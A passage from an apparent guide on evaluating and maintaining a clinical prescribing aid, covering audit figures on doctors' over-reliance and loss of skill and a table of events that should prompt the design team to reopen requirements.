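|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 40 | 24 |
| Right first answers that doctors gave up | 8 | 4 |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 17% |
| Wrong doses accepted | 26 (43%) | 38 (63%) |

In the prescribing example, the over-reliance rate has improved slightly, but doctors accept many more wrong doses. They now make the same mistake as the aid before they see its suggestion, so these cases no longer count towards the rate. Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers measure loss of skill as well as reliance. To do this, doctors could treat some invented patients without the aid at each test.

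### When to reopen the requirements

The team should decide before release which results will make it reconsider the design, because once a hospital depends on the software, people have reasons to explain away a bad audit. The team can link each possible change to a part of the design process.

| What happens | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| An update changes how often or how the software fails | Revise the list of seeded errors and repeat the test |
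| An audit finds more accepted errors than the limit allows | Observe and interview users before changing the screen |
| Users handle more cases than they did in the trial | Reduce the workload, or test at the new level |
| A new group starts using the software | Study how they work, then test with them |
| An accident involves an error that nobody predicted | Return to the hazard analysis and look for a missing requirement |
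| Users find a way around a safeguard | Find out what the safeguard costs them, and redesign it |

Some of these problems can't wait for a redesign. The hospital should name someone who can switch off the aid, or part of it, while the team investigates. Doctors also need enough practice without the aid to prescribe safely when that happens.
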